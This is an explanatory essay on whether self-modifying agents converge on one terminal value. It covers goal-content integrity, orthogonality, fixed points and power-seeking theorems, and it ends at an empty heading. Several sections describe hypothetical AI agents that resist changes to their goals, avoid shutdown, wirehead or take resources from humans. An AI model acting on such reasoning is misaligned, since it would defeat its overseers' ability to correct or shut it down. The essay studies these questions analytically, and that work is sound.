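# Can stability under self-modification single out one terminal value?

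## What would it mean for stability to single out a value?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses its actions to get the results it prefers. Some agents can also change themselves. People do so slowly and within narrow limits, but a program with access to its own code could in principle change itself quickly and thoroughly, including the part that sets its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, pointed out that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough means of acting on it can in principle modify itself.

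Some writers hold that only one ultimate aim, such as intelligence or survival, would last in an agent that can rewrite itself without limit. Others hold that such an agent would preserve almost any aim it started with, and still others that the proofs of preservation cover only idealised agents. These positions are hard to compare without a clear definition of "singling out" an aim.

### Values, successors and self-modification

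A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants because it helps to get something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the theory of AI, illustrates the difference in his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone pockets their car keys to drive to a shop and buy chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate. They no longer believe the keys will help them get chocolate, so they stop wanting the keys and take them out of their pocket. They still want chocolate, so they order a chocolate pizza.

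A utility function represents an agent's terminal values by giving each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In the same essay, a sister has pneumonia, and the outcome in which she lives has utility 1 and the one in which she dies has utility 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given the act, so giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. Penicillin itself has no utility in this sum. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the probabilities and the agent's choice would change, but its utility function would not. An agent can therefore revise its plans and subgoals without changing its terminal values.

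*Terminal Value*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, warns that the concept does not fit all AI systems, and that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. A forum post, *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*, raises a similar doubt by comparing values to genes. The genes for chlorophyll came early and later genes grew to depend on them, so evolution hardly ever alters them. If values are like that, a "terminal" value is just one that would be hard to remove. Most of the arguments about self-modification nevertheless assume an agent with a definite utility function.

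Self-modification is when an agent changes its own program, including its values. A smoker who takes a drug to dull her craving does something like this. A shopkeeper who chooses and trains the person who will run the shop after him produces a successor, but the theory treats the two cases alike. *seeking collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on the problem, describes self-modification as one agent (the predecessor) deliberately modifying another (the successor), where the two are usually the same agent at different times.

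### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

An agent with a given feature is reflectively consistent in that feature if it would approve a successor that shares it. It is reflectively stable in that feature if it would approve only successors that share the feature. Yudkowsky's definition in *Reflective stability* includes the words "in some regard", which matter because an agent can be stable in what it values but unstable in how it chooses.

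His example of stability is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent whose utility function counts only paperclips and which always picks the act with the highest expected utility. If it is offered a new program with a different goal, it predicts that running the program would lead to fewer paperclips, so it declines and approves only other paperclip maximizers. That prediction is the core of the general argument for value preservation.

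His contrasting example is the satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Satisficing is reflectively consistent, because a satisficer can accept another satisficer as its successor. But it is not reflectively stable, because a satisficer can also accept a maximizer, which can be expected to meet or exceed the threshold. *Agents that don’t become maximisers* explains that a plan with higher expected utility never ranks lower by the satisficer's standard, so a satisficer may always act as a maximizer would. A maximizer, however, may not choose a plan merely because it reaches the threshold.

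Satisficers may not even be consistent. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that turning into a maximizer is often the easiest way for a satisficer to reach its threshold, and a commenter, BruceyB, supplied a case in which it is the only way. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips. She enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expectation before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, and her expectation would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer. Such cases support the claim in *not all non maximisers become maximisers* that satisficers are not always reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky's classification holds where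 a satisficer could reach its threshold by remaining a satisficer, which Sally cannot do.

Whether a satisficer has a reason to rewrite itself depends on how one defines a satisficer. Sally has to rewrite herself only because she judges one move at a time. If she had chosen a whole strategy before the toss, she could have resolved to refuse the 9. And if the threshold is part of her utility function, so that she values ten paperclips no more than nine, her expected utility is 8.5 under either program and she gains nothing from the rewrite. Not every agent that falls short of maximizing drifts towards it, either. An agent that wants its expected utility to lie between two bounds has a reason not to become a straightforward maximizer of that utility, because a maximizer might exceed the upper bound.

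For the question about values, though, the most important fact about Sally is that the rewrite changes her rule for choosing but not her terminal value. She counts paperclips both before and after it. Self-modification could push every agent towards maximizing without determining what they maximize.

### Three claims about fixed points

The question becomes sharper if one treats self-modification as a map. Let *v* stand for an agent's terminal values, and let *f*(*v*) stand for the terminal values of the successor it produces. The successor produces a successor in turn, with values *f*(*f*(*v*)), and so on. A fixed point is a value that the process leaves unchanged, so that *f*(*v*) = *v*. One can then make any of three claims:

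- Persistence: at least one value is a fixed point.
- Uniqueness: exactly one value is a fixed point.
- Attraction: there is one fixed point towards which agents move from every starting value.

Persistence alone does not single out a value. If every agent kept whatever values it had, then *f*(*v*) = *v* for every *v*, and every value would be a fixed point, just as a marble on a level table stays wherever it is put. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), illustrates this with Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. A paperclip maximizer refuses to stop wanting paperclips for the same reason. Both sets of values survive reflection, so reflection does not single out either one. Self-improvement would not remove the difference either, because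 an AI that plays poker badly has a reason to play better whatever it wants, but a paperclip maximizer has no comparable reason to change its desire for paperclips.

If there is only one fixed point, stability singles out a value in the sense that no other could last. But agents that start with another value may never reach it. Suppose there were only three possible values, A, B and C. Agents with A keep it, agents with B build successors with C, and agents with C build successors with B. A is then the only fixed point, but a line of agents that begins with B alternates between B and C forever.

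Attraction is the stronger sense. It means that every agent ends up with the same value, whatever value it started with, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Attraction implies uniqueness, because an agent that started at a second fixed point would stay there.

An argument that stability singles out a value therefore has to establish uniqueness or attraction. If the proposed value is survival, the argument must show both that an agent that values survival would keep valuing it and that agents with other values would lose them. If the reasoning for the first claim applies equally well to an agent that values paperclips, it counts against the conclusion.

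The mathematics of fixed points has the same division. Schauder's theorem guarantees, under certain conditions, that a map has at least one fixed point, but there may be many. The contraction mapping theorem guarantees exactly one, and repeatedly applying the map converges to it from any starting point. But this theorem requires much more: each application must shrink the distance between any two points by at least some constant factor. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) applies theorems of both types to the goals of self-modifying systems. Contraction is not the only way to get a single attractor, but it illustrates the kind of premise needed to argue for one final value. Any two agents with different values would have to build successors whose values are closer together than their own, whereas agents that preserve their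 values keep the distance the same.

A designer could build in convergence. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* proposes a "meta-function" that would guide an agent's developing aims to an equilibrium acceptable to humans. But in that case the designer's choice of map, rather than the general ability of agents to rewrite themselves, determines the value.

In a middle case, the surface has several hollows, and a stable value attracts only nearby values. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) gives a rough picture of this case from 54 runs in which language models went through repeated rounds of self-improvement and wrote statements of value into their own prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the sets of value words overlapped by 0.59 on average between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models. Words in a prompt are weak evidence about terminal values, but differences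 between models persisted, whereas a single attractor for all starting points would have removed them.

The map *f* simplifies in two ways. First, it treats *f*(*v*) as a single value, but an agent would often approve several different successors, as the satisficer does, and *f*(*v*) is then a set of values. Reflective consistency requires only that *v* be in the set, while reflective stability requires that *v* be its only member. Second, *f* covers only the values an agent would approve, and its actual successor may have different ones. Even a reflectively stable agent may make a mistake in the rewrite and pass on values it never meant to. This is a form of value drift, a change that the agent's earlier values did not call for.

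### What "unbounded" adds

If an agent can modify itself without limit, even a small risk of losing a value at each change is serious. If each change independently preserved the value with probability 0.99, the value would survive a hundred changes with probability of about 0.37, and a thousand with probability of about 0.00004. The value has a chance of lasting forever only if the risk shrinks from one change to the next, fast enough that the sum of the risks is finite.

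There is also no limit on what the agent may change. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experimental "hyperagents", programs with one part that solves tasks and another that can modify the whole program, including itself. In terms of the map, the agent can rewrite *f* as well as *v*. A value that is a fixed point under the current self-modification procedure may not be one under a later procedure, so a lasting value must also survive changes to the procedure.

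Lastly, there is no ceiling on the intelligence reached. This excludes only values that work against intelligence. For example, Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Every value that intelligence helps achieve remains, including making paperclips.

Conclusions about agents with unlimited self-modification may not carry over to limited ones. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) assumes unlimited self-modification as the worst case, because worst-case results will then also hold for agents with less freedom. This reasoning is sound for a bound on how badly an agent can do, but not for a prediction about which value it ends with, because an agent that can make only three changes may run out of them well before it reaches the value an unlimited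 agent would settle on.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known claim about intelligence and values, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal value. The philosopher Bostrom, who named and defended it, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes two forms of the claim. The weak form says that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own workings. If a person could work out how to make paperclips for pay, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them.

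Both forms concern what is possible, not how often agents with a given value will arise. Bostrom notes that a combination may be logically possible but hard to build in practice, and Arbital notes that particular designs may not accommodate every goal. How common a value becomes could also depend on competition between agents, even if each agent kept its own values perfectly.

Arbital contrasts orthogonality with what it calls inevitablist theses, such as the claim that any AI, however built, will end up pursuing only its own survival as a final end. That claim is close to the attraction claim. The weak form of orthogonality does not refute the attraction claim, because a brilliant paperclip maximizer might exist and later rewrite itself to pursue something else. Bostrom allows that there may be "dynamical constraints" on minds that can modify themselves. The strong form does conflict with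 the attraction claim, because Arbital counts any special difficulty in working out how to keep pursuing a goal as evidence against orthogonality. But this means the strong form already includes a claim about stability, so anyone who cites it against the idea of a single final value assumes part of what is in dispute. The strong form needs separate support, which Arbital looks for in mathematical designs for reflective agents. All of these designs so far leave the choice of utility function free.

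Some views fit neither camp. Arbital attributes one to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, with the caveat that it may not be quoting him correctly. He gives significant probability, though less than to his main hypothesis, to the idea that only some tractable utility functions can be stable under reflection in powerful agents with limited computing resources. This might be because internal retraining can adequately supervise only goals about an agent's own sense data. If the idea is right, many values would not last, but a great many others still could.

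## Why would an agent keep the terminal values it has?

The usual argument for value preservation is that an agent has to judge any change to its values by its current values, and by that standard the change nearly always looks bad. Three writers gave the argument its standard form between 2006 and 2012.

### The first statements

In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that an AI with free access to its own code could change its goals but might not want to. As an example, he said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that other people not die. He was answering people who thought that nobody could build a reliably friendly AI, because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its code and so break any constraint.

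In the better-known version, Gandhi refuses the pill. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* explains that he refuses because he would go on to murder people if he took it, and more people would be dead as a result. He doesn't need any special attachment to his own character, since the deaths are reason enough. He does need to know what the pill does, because he would take it if he mistook it for aspirin.

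Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) applied the same idea to AI in general, arguing that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, he imagined an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would not only stop serving its original goal but work against it. He also expected self-improving systems to make their goals explicit. A system's first goals may be only implicit in an algorithm, and later versions of the system will keep rewriting the code. Those versions can serve the present goals only if the system has stated them clearly.

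Bostrom named the idea "goal-content integrity" in 2012. An agent is more likely to act in the future to achieve its present final goals if it still has those goals then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He credited Omohundro with pioneering work but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, he remarked, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Describing this as a reason makes the argument easier to assess, because the argument then rests only on means and ends and applies even to an agent with no urge to stay as it is.

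### The derivation

Suppose an agent with the utility function *U* is considering a change to another function, *V*. It can produce a successor with either function, and the two successors would be equally capable and have the same plans to choose from.

1. Each successor would carry out the plan that does best by its own function. Call these plans *P*(*U*) and *P*(*V*).
2. The agent predicts what would happen under each plan.
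3. It scores both predictions by *U*, because *U* is the function it has when it makes the choice.
4. No available plan has a higher expected *U* than *P*(*U*), since the first successor picks its plan for exactly that reason. *P*(*V*) can therefore equal it at best.
5. So the agent produces the successor with *U*, unless the two plans happen to tie.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains this step with an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. The AI needs some way to decide which goal is better. Since it has not switched yet, it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, so it will probably keep the old one.

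For example, an agent that wants paperclips could keep that value or switch to wanting staples. If it keeps the value, its successor will make 1,000 paperclips. If it switches, its successor will use the same wire to make 1,000 staples and no paperclips. A second agent, which wants staples, must choose between the same two successors.

| Successor's terminal value | What it makes | Score for the agent that wants paperclips | Score for the agent that wants staples |
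|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 1,000 paperclips, no staples | 1,000 | 0 |
| Staples | no paperclips, 1,000 staples | 0 | 1,000 |

Each agent compares 1,000 with 0, so the first keeps wanting paperclips and the second keeps wanting staples. They agree completely about what each successor would do, so neither could change the other's mind by pointing out a fact it had missed.

### Why the argument favours no value in particular

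The five steps don't depend on what *U* counts. If human welfare replaced staples, the agent would compare a successor that cures 1,000 patients with one that cures none, and it would keep its concern for patients by the same reasoning. Paperclips, staples and welfare are all equally fixed points, so the argument shows that an agent would keep the terminal value it has, but doesn't single out one value.

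Omohundro told his audience in 2008 that he did not care what a system's goal was. He predicted that systems would converge on a particular architecture, a rational agent with an explicit utility function, rather than on a particular goal. Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another that calculates the digits of pi forever. If goal-content integrity holds for a benevolent machine, it also holds for these two.

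Anyone who says that an intelligent agent would trade paperclips for something better has to explain which standard the agent would use to judge what is better, and the only standard in the derivation is the one the agent already has. Yudkowsky's chapter illustrates the problem with old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if an alien with a wholly different evolutionary history would find her attractive. The illustrator might argue that the alien would discover that human skin is softer than an exoskeleton and use its advanced technology to make itself prefer soft skin. Yudkowsky replies that perhaps it could, but an alien that likes hard exoskeletons has no wish to like soft skin. The illustrator's argument assumes that the alien would choose between tastes by a human standard.

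Each of these agents wants to preserve its values, but that doesn't make preservation a terminal value they share. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) notes that preserving the value system is an *instrumental* goal for most value systems. The paperclip agent protects its own function because doing so leads to paperclips. It has no interest in protecting the staple agent's function, and would overwrite it if that freed some wire.

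Stability doesn't single out survival either. Bostrom calls goal-content integrity "in a sense even more fundamental than survival", at least for software, which can switch bodies or make exact copies of itself. Suppose the paperclip agent could delete itself and leave behind a different machine with the same goal that would make 1,200 paperclips, 200 more than the agent would make itself. The agent would delete itself to get the extra paperclips. An agent that valued its own survival for its own sake would refuse and keep that value, but for the same reason that the staple agent keeps valuing staples.

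### What an agent would still change

The derivation protects only terminal values, and much of what looks like an agent's character may be instrumental. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs*, a forum post, contrasts Gandhi with someone who has to care about avoiding pollen because an allergy to it stops them from thinking straight. A drug that cured the allergy would remove this concern, and they wouldn't miss it. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares, treats curiosity as a rough substitute for calculating the value of information. An agent that could do this calculation explicitly, and had never come to value curiosity for its own sake, might remove its curiosity. Humans do value curiosity for its own sake, but the page adds that this was not inevitable.

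The argument also allows an agent to accept a rewrite that endangers its terminal values, if the expected result is better by those values. Suppose a rewrite would raise the paperclip agent's output from 1,000 to 1,200, but with probability *p* would corrupt its value and leave it making staples, which score zero. The expected score is then (1 − *p*) × 1,200, which is more than 1,000 whenever *p* is below one in six. At a risk of one in ten, the expected score is 1,080, so the agent accepts the rewrite. If many such agents faced this choice, about a tenth of them would end up wanting staples, even though each chose correctly by the values it had at the time.

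Arbital distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having them. An agent will want them if it chooses actions by their consequences and understands how its code affects what happens in the world. To have them, it must also be skilled at self-modification, or cautious enough to leave its code alone until it is. A less advanced agent might find no way to improve itself while preserving its preferences, even though it would choose one if it could. Yudkowsky suggested in 2006 that an AI might solve this problem by proving its modifications correct, as engineers do with computer chip designs. Such proofs would rest on assumptions not examined here, and the claim so far is only about what an agent would choose.

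### Values that fail the test

The fourth step assumes that a utility function affects the score only through the plans it leads a successor to choose. If having the function matters in some other way, the agent may score higher by *U* if it gives *U* up. Miller and colleagues ask why, if the behaviour of an agent with *V* would score higher by *U*, the agent doesn't simply behave that way and keep *U*. They answer that in some situations the best behaviour includes changing *U*. One group of such situations involves other agents, who may threaten the agent or pay it to change. The other group arises from the content of *U* itself, and there stability does rule out some terminal values.

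Suppose an agent wants no agent to have this very value. Its utility is minus the number of agents that have the value, and it is the only one that does. It scores −1 if it keeps the value and 0 if it switches to valuing paperclips, so it switches, and the value is not a fixed point. But it would also score 0 by switching to staples or human welfare, provided its successor didn't bring the old value back, so the old value doesn't determine which value replaces it.

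In his 2008 talk, Omohundro gave a stranger example of a system whose utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. The system does best by overwriting the stored function with one that always returns zero. After that it is indifferent to everything, including what it becomes next, since every successor scores zero. The new function is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Omohundro thought the original function was very obscure and probably not one that anybody would want to build.

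Other values can be satisfied only if the agent replaces them with a specific value. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that certain values, such as compassion, motivate. It rewrites itself to be compassionate and then stops changing, because a compassionate agent expects that people would suffer more if it changed again. The original value specified this destination and could have specified making staples instead, so the change only superficially resembles attraction. Such replacements also need not end in a stable value. For example, each value in an endless numbered series could require only a successor with the next value, and a line of agents that began anywhere in the series would change forever.

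An agent may also delete part of its utility function to save storage, if that part takes up a lot of space and will probably never matter. Suppose the paperclip agent could make five more paperclips with the resources it uses to store a clause about some remote contingency. If the contingency has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and the agent would lose 1,000 paperclips by meeting it without the clause, then keeping the clause saves one paperclip on average, so the agent deletes it. Such deletions remove only the parts of the agent's values that hardly affect what it does.

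An agent can change what it pursues without changing its terminal values. For example, it might want one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Miller and colleagues note that settling the conjecture gives the agent no need to change its utility function, which already covered both possibilities.

The other case is "wireheading", named after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button and ignored food. A chess robot that counts its wins in a register could raise the count without playing. If its utility is the number of games it wins, it gains nothing by tampering with the register. Tampering is its best option if its utility is the number in the register, but then it never valued chess for its own sake. Miller and colleagues conclude that in such a case the designers were wrong about the agent's final goal. Either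 way the agent keeps the value it had, so wireheading is another fixed point, and agents with other values have no reason to move towards it.

All the values that fail the test outright refer to the agent's own utility function or to who has it. Some values of this kind still pass. For example, an agent that wants at least one agent to have this very value would keep it. Values about the rest of the world pass if they give the agent a reason to care what its successor does. (An agent that cares only about the next minute has no such reason once the minute is over.) There are infinitely many values that pass in this way. Suppose one agent wants exactly 1 paperclip to exist, another exactly 2, another exactly 3, and so on, and each loses a point for every paperclip too many or too few. The agent that wants 1,000 would lose a point by becoming the one that wants 1,001, so it keeps its value,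 which makes that value a fixed point, and the same is true of each of the others.

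## Do greater intelligence and longer horizons leave only one value?

The derivation compares successors that are equally capable and have the same plans to choose from. But an agent that improves itself without limit also becomes more intelligent, and it may plan over increasingly long periods. Some people think these changes eventually remove every value except one. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer would discover that paperclips had never been its terminal value.

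### The argument from invariance

In its strongest form, the argument starts from the difference between terminal and instrumental values.

1. If an agent stops wanting something because it has learned more, then it wanted that thing only as a means. The chocolate buyer dropped the car keys for this reason.
2. A more intelligent agent knows more about what leads to what. An agent with a longer horizon counts the results of its acts further into the future, so it takes account of consequences it used to ignore.
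3. A terminal value must therefore be invariant, which means that it stays the same however far intelligence and horizon grow. Whatever the agent would drop at some higher level was never terminal, and only what survives in the limit counts.
4. As intelligence and horizon grow, agents with very different aims put more and more of their effort into the same things, such as gaining knowledge, gathering resources and staying in existence. In the limit they do nothing else.
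5. So only one terminal value survives, and it is intelligence, power or survival, depending on who is making the argument.

The fourth step is the most persuasive. Imagine a version of chess in which the winner may arrange all the pieces in any pattern. One player wants to make a smiley face and another a spiral. Each has to win first, so if both are perfect players, they choose their moves in the same way, and nobody watching could tell them apart until the game was over. Some defenders of the argument add that with an infinite planning horizon the game never has to end. The best way to pursue any long-term goal is then to keep expanding the agent's intelligence and resources.

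The earlier steps also have problems, because an agent can lose a terminal value without learning anything, for example if a fault corrupts its memory. Someone who preferred chocolate ice cream at twenty may prefer vanilla at forty without having learned anything new about either. So the fact that an agent dropped a value shows that the value was never terminal only if learning caused the agent to drop it. One could instead define a terminal value as whatever lasts in the limit, but that would make terminal values last by definition without showing which values they are.

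An agent's values may also never settle on a limit. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who has two buttons and wants only to push the left one as many times as possible. Pushing it makes her want only to push the right one, and pushing the right one changes her desire back. The best way for her to achieve her goal is to change it, so she pushes the left button. Her values then keep alternating, and more intelligence would not stop this.

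### Two meanings of "invariant"

Suppose the first three steps are sound for agents that do settle. "Terminal values are invariant" can still mean either of two things:

- Each agent keeps its own value. Whatever it wants for its own sake now, it will want at every higher level of intelligence and with every longer horizon.
- All agents end with the same value, which is the attraction claim.

The conclusion requires all agents to end with the same value, but the first three steps support only the claim that each agent keeps its own. An agent that wants paperclips at every level passes the invariance test, and so does an agent that wants staples at every level. The fact that every agent has some lasting value does not imply that they all share one, just as the fact that everybody has a mother does not imply that everybody has the same mother.

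The fourth step doesn't close this gap, because it concerns what agents do rather than what they want for its own sake. The argument's own test also counts against its favoured candidates. If the paperclip agent learned that becoming more intelligent would never again lead to more paperclips, it would stop trying to become more intelligent. By the first step, then, intelligence was only ever a means for this agent. No such discovery about causes and effects would make it stop wanting paperclips, so the same test leaves paperclips as a terminal value.

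### A model with doubling resources

In a simple model of the effect of a longer horizon, an agent starts with one unit of resources. The stock doubles each period until the agent turns all of it into paperclips or staples, at one item per unit. If the agent does this after *t* periods, it makes 2ᵗ items.

With ten periods available, an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants staples both wait for all ten, then make 1,024 paperclips and 1,024 staples respectively. With twenty periods, they both wait for all twenty, and each makes 1,048,576 of the item it wants. The longer horizon doubles the time during which the two agents behave identically, but their last acts still differ.

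The longer horizon also gives each agent a stronger reason to keep its value. If the paperclip agent switched to wanting staples at the start, it would lose 1,024 paperclips with the shorter horizon and over a million with the longer one.

A third agent, which wants resources for their own sake, would also wait, then keep its 1,024 units at the end instead of converting them. If every agent's values converged on power, they would all keep their resources in the last period, but nothing in the model makes the paperclip agent do so.

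### When there is no last period

Now suppose that there is no last period and that the agent cares about distant paperclips as much as near ones. Whatever date the agent sets for converting, waiting one more period would be better. But never converting is worst of all, because it produces no paperclips. So no plan is best, and the claim that every goal has the same best path fails in the case it was meant for.

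An agent that asked each period whether to convert its resources now or wait until the next would always wait, and would never make anything. By its own standard it would have done as badly as possible, so its waiting wouldn't mean that it had come to value resources. A more sensible agent might pick some distant date, stick to it, and then make paperclips or staples just as before.

The problem resembles Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox. In a simple version, an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It leaves the button alone today because it expects its successor, which will want the same thing, to see to it tomorrow. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. That agent could carry out a best plan by pressing the button at once, but it fails because it relies on successors that reason as it does. In the doubling model, the agent can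 predict everything correctly and still have no best plan.

Even if both agents wait forever, their values differ, because a value also determines what an agent would do in circumstances that never arise. If both learned that growth would stop after the thirtieth period, one would make 1,073,741,824 paperclips and the other would make the same number of staples. The agents also wait forever only because each must convert its whole stock at once. Without that rule, an agent could let one unit grow to two each period, convert one and keep the other. The paperclip agent could then make a paperclip every period forever and the staple agent a staple, so their behavior would visibly differ from the start.

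Agents may also care less about the future than about the present. A discount factor *d* is the fraction of its value that a paperclip keeps if it arrives one period later. With *d* = 0.4, a paperclip next period is worth 0.4 of a paperclip now. Converting after *t* periods is worth (2*d*)ᵗ. If *d* is below one half, this shrinks as *t* grows, so both agents convert at once and there is no shared phase. In a similar case from Gallow, Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to improve her intelligence or gather resources would just delay the delivery. If *d* is above one half, waiting always looks better, and without a last period there is again no best plan.

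The argument assumes that horizon grows along with intelligence. A more intelligent agent can predict events further ahead, but how much it cares about them is part of its values. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.4 could raise it to 0.9. Its successor would wait all ten available periods and make 1,024 paperclips. By the agent's present standard, these are worth 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11 of a paperclip now, which is less than the one paperclip it could make immediately. It therefore keeps its short horizon for the same reason that it keeps wanting paperclips.

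### How widely do agents share means?

The argument fails to establish a shared end, but it draws on a widely held view about means. Bostrom and others call something a convergent instrumental goal if it helps achieve a wide range of final goals. Several writers have tried to make this idea precise but disagree about how much it covers.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model the universe as separate regions. The agent acts in every region at each step, and its actions may use or produce resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region but can gather resources there and recover any it spends doing so. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy involves gathering resources from that region. The same holds for an agent that does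 care about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

The example is a universe of bits, each 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others.

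A small example has three regions of four bits each, and every bit starts at 0. One agent gives each 1 in the first region a weight of 2 and each 1 in the second a weight of 1. Another agent reverses these weights, and neither cares about the third region. Each new 1 requires burning one bit, so twelve bits allow at most six 1s. With enough time, the agents produce the following results.

| Region | Agent that favours the first region | Agent that favours the second region |
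|---|---|---|
| First | four 1s | two 1s, two Xs |
| Second | two 1s, two Xs | four 1s |
| Third | four Xs | four Xs |

The two agents want different things, since each scores its own result at 10 and the other's at 8. Someone who could see only the third region would think they wanted the same thing, because both burn all of it. Their means also differ in part, since each burns half of the region that the other values most. One agent may therefore burn as fuel what another wanted to keep. The chess example leaves out this possibility because the winner gets every piece back.

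Benson-Tilsen and Soares also respond to the AI researcher Mark Waser, who had argued that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour because trade and cooperation help with most goals. In their model, agents trade, but only as long as trade brings them more than they could get by force or other means. An agent that valued cooperation for its own sake would keep cooperating past that point.

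Gallow finds that agents with different desires agree much less about means. He gives an imagined agent, Sia, random desires by assigning a number at random to each way the world could be. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. Over the whole range of desires, he finds only three biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence, and he argues that wanting more choices later is not the same as wanting power in any ordinary sense. The bias towards preserving desires would help to maintain differences in values between agents.

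The two analyses differ partly because they make different assumptions about costs. An agent that is indifferent to a region can treat it purely as a source of energy, whereas Sia's random desires may concern anything, including what she must do to get resources. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the money isn't worth the time it would take. He also argues against assuming that costs would be trivial for a superintelligence, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want, and nobody has said what Sia wants.

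In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim about power. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it offers everything the other does and more. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what such agents tend to choose.

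His proof uses two kinds of power that are hard to compare. With four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one scores 1 by ruling out the bad outcome and only 5/6 with the second option. An agent that wants just one of the four scores 1/3 with the first option and 1/2 with the second. The two agents would disagree about which option gives more power, so even as a means, power is partly defined by what an agent already wants.

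Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer any other situation, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. But he assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change. His results therefore describe agents that keep their values while seeking power, and can't be evidence that seeking power replaces those values.

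Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doubts that such theorems support fears of AI taking power from humanity. He separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He finds it unsurprising that an agent indifferent to humans would take their resources, and compares this with how he treats coffee beans. He adds that designers could give a large weight to the region where humans live, and the agent in the bit universe would then move resources into that region.

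Thorstad makes his point about weights while discussing catastrophe, but it also bears on which values last. The designers' choice of weights can affect the final result only if the agent keeps them. If every agent came to value only power, the initial weights would make no difference in the long run. The theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares gives no reason to expect this, because it assumes that the agent's utility function is fixed.

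Thorstad also criticises arguments that count possible goals. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, and colleagues argued in 2021 that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same method of counting implies that most agents would go there. Objecting that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much alike would make the prediction depend on how the agent values states, not on how many there are.

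### Why a shared means is not a shared end

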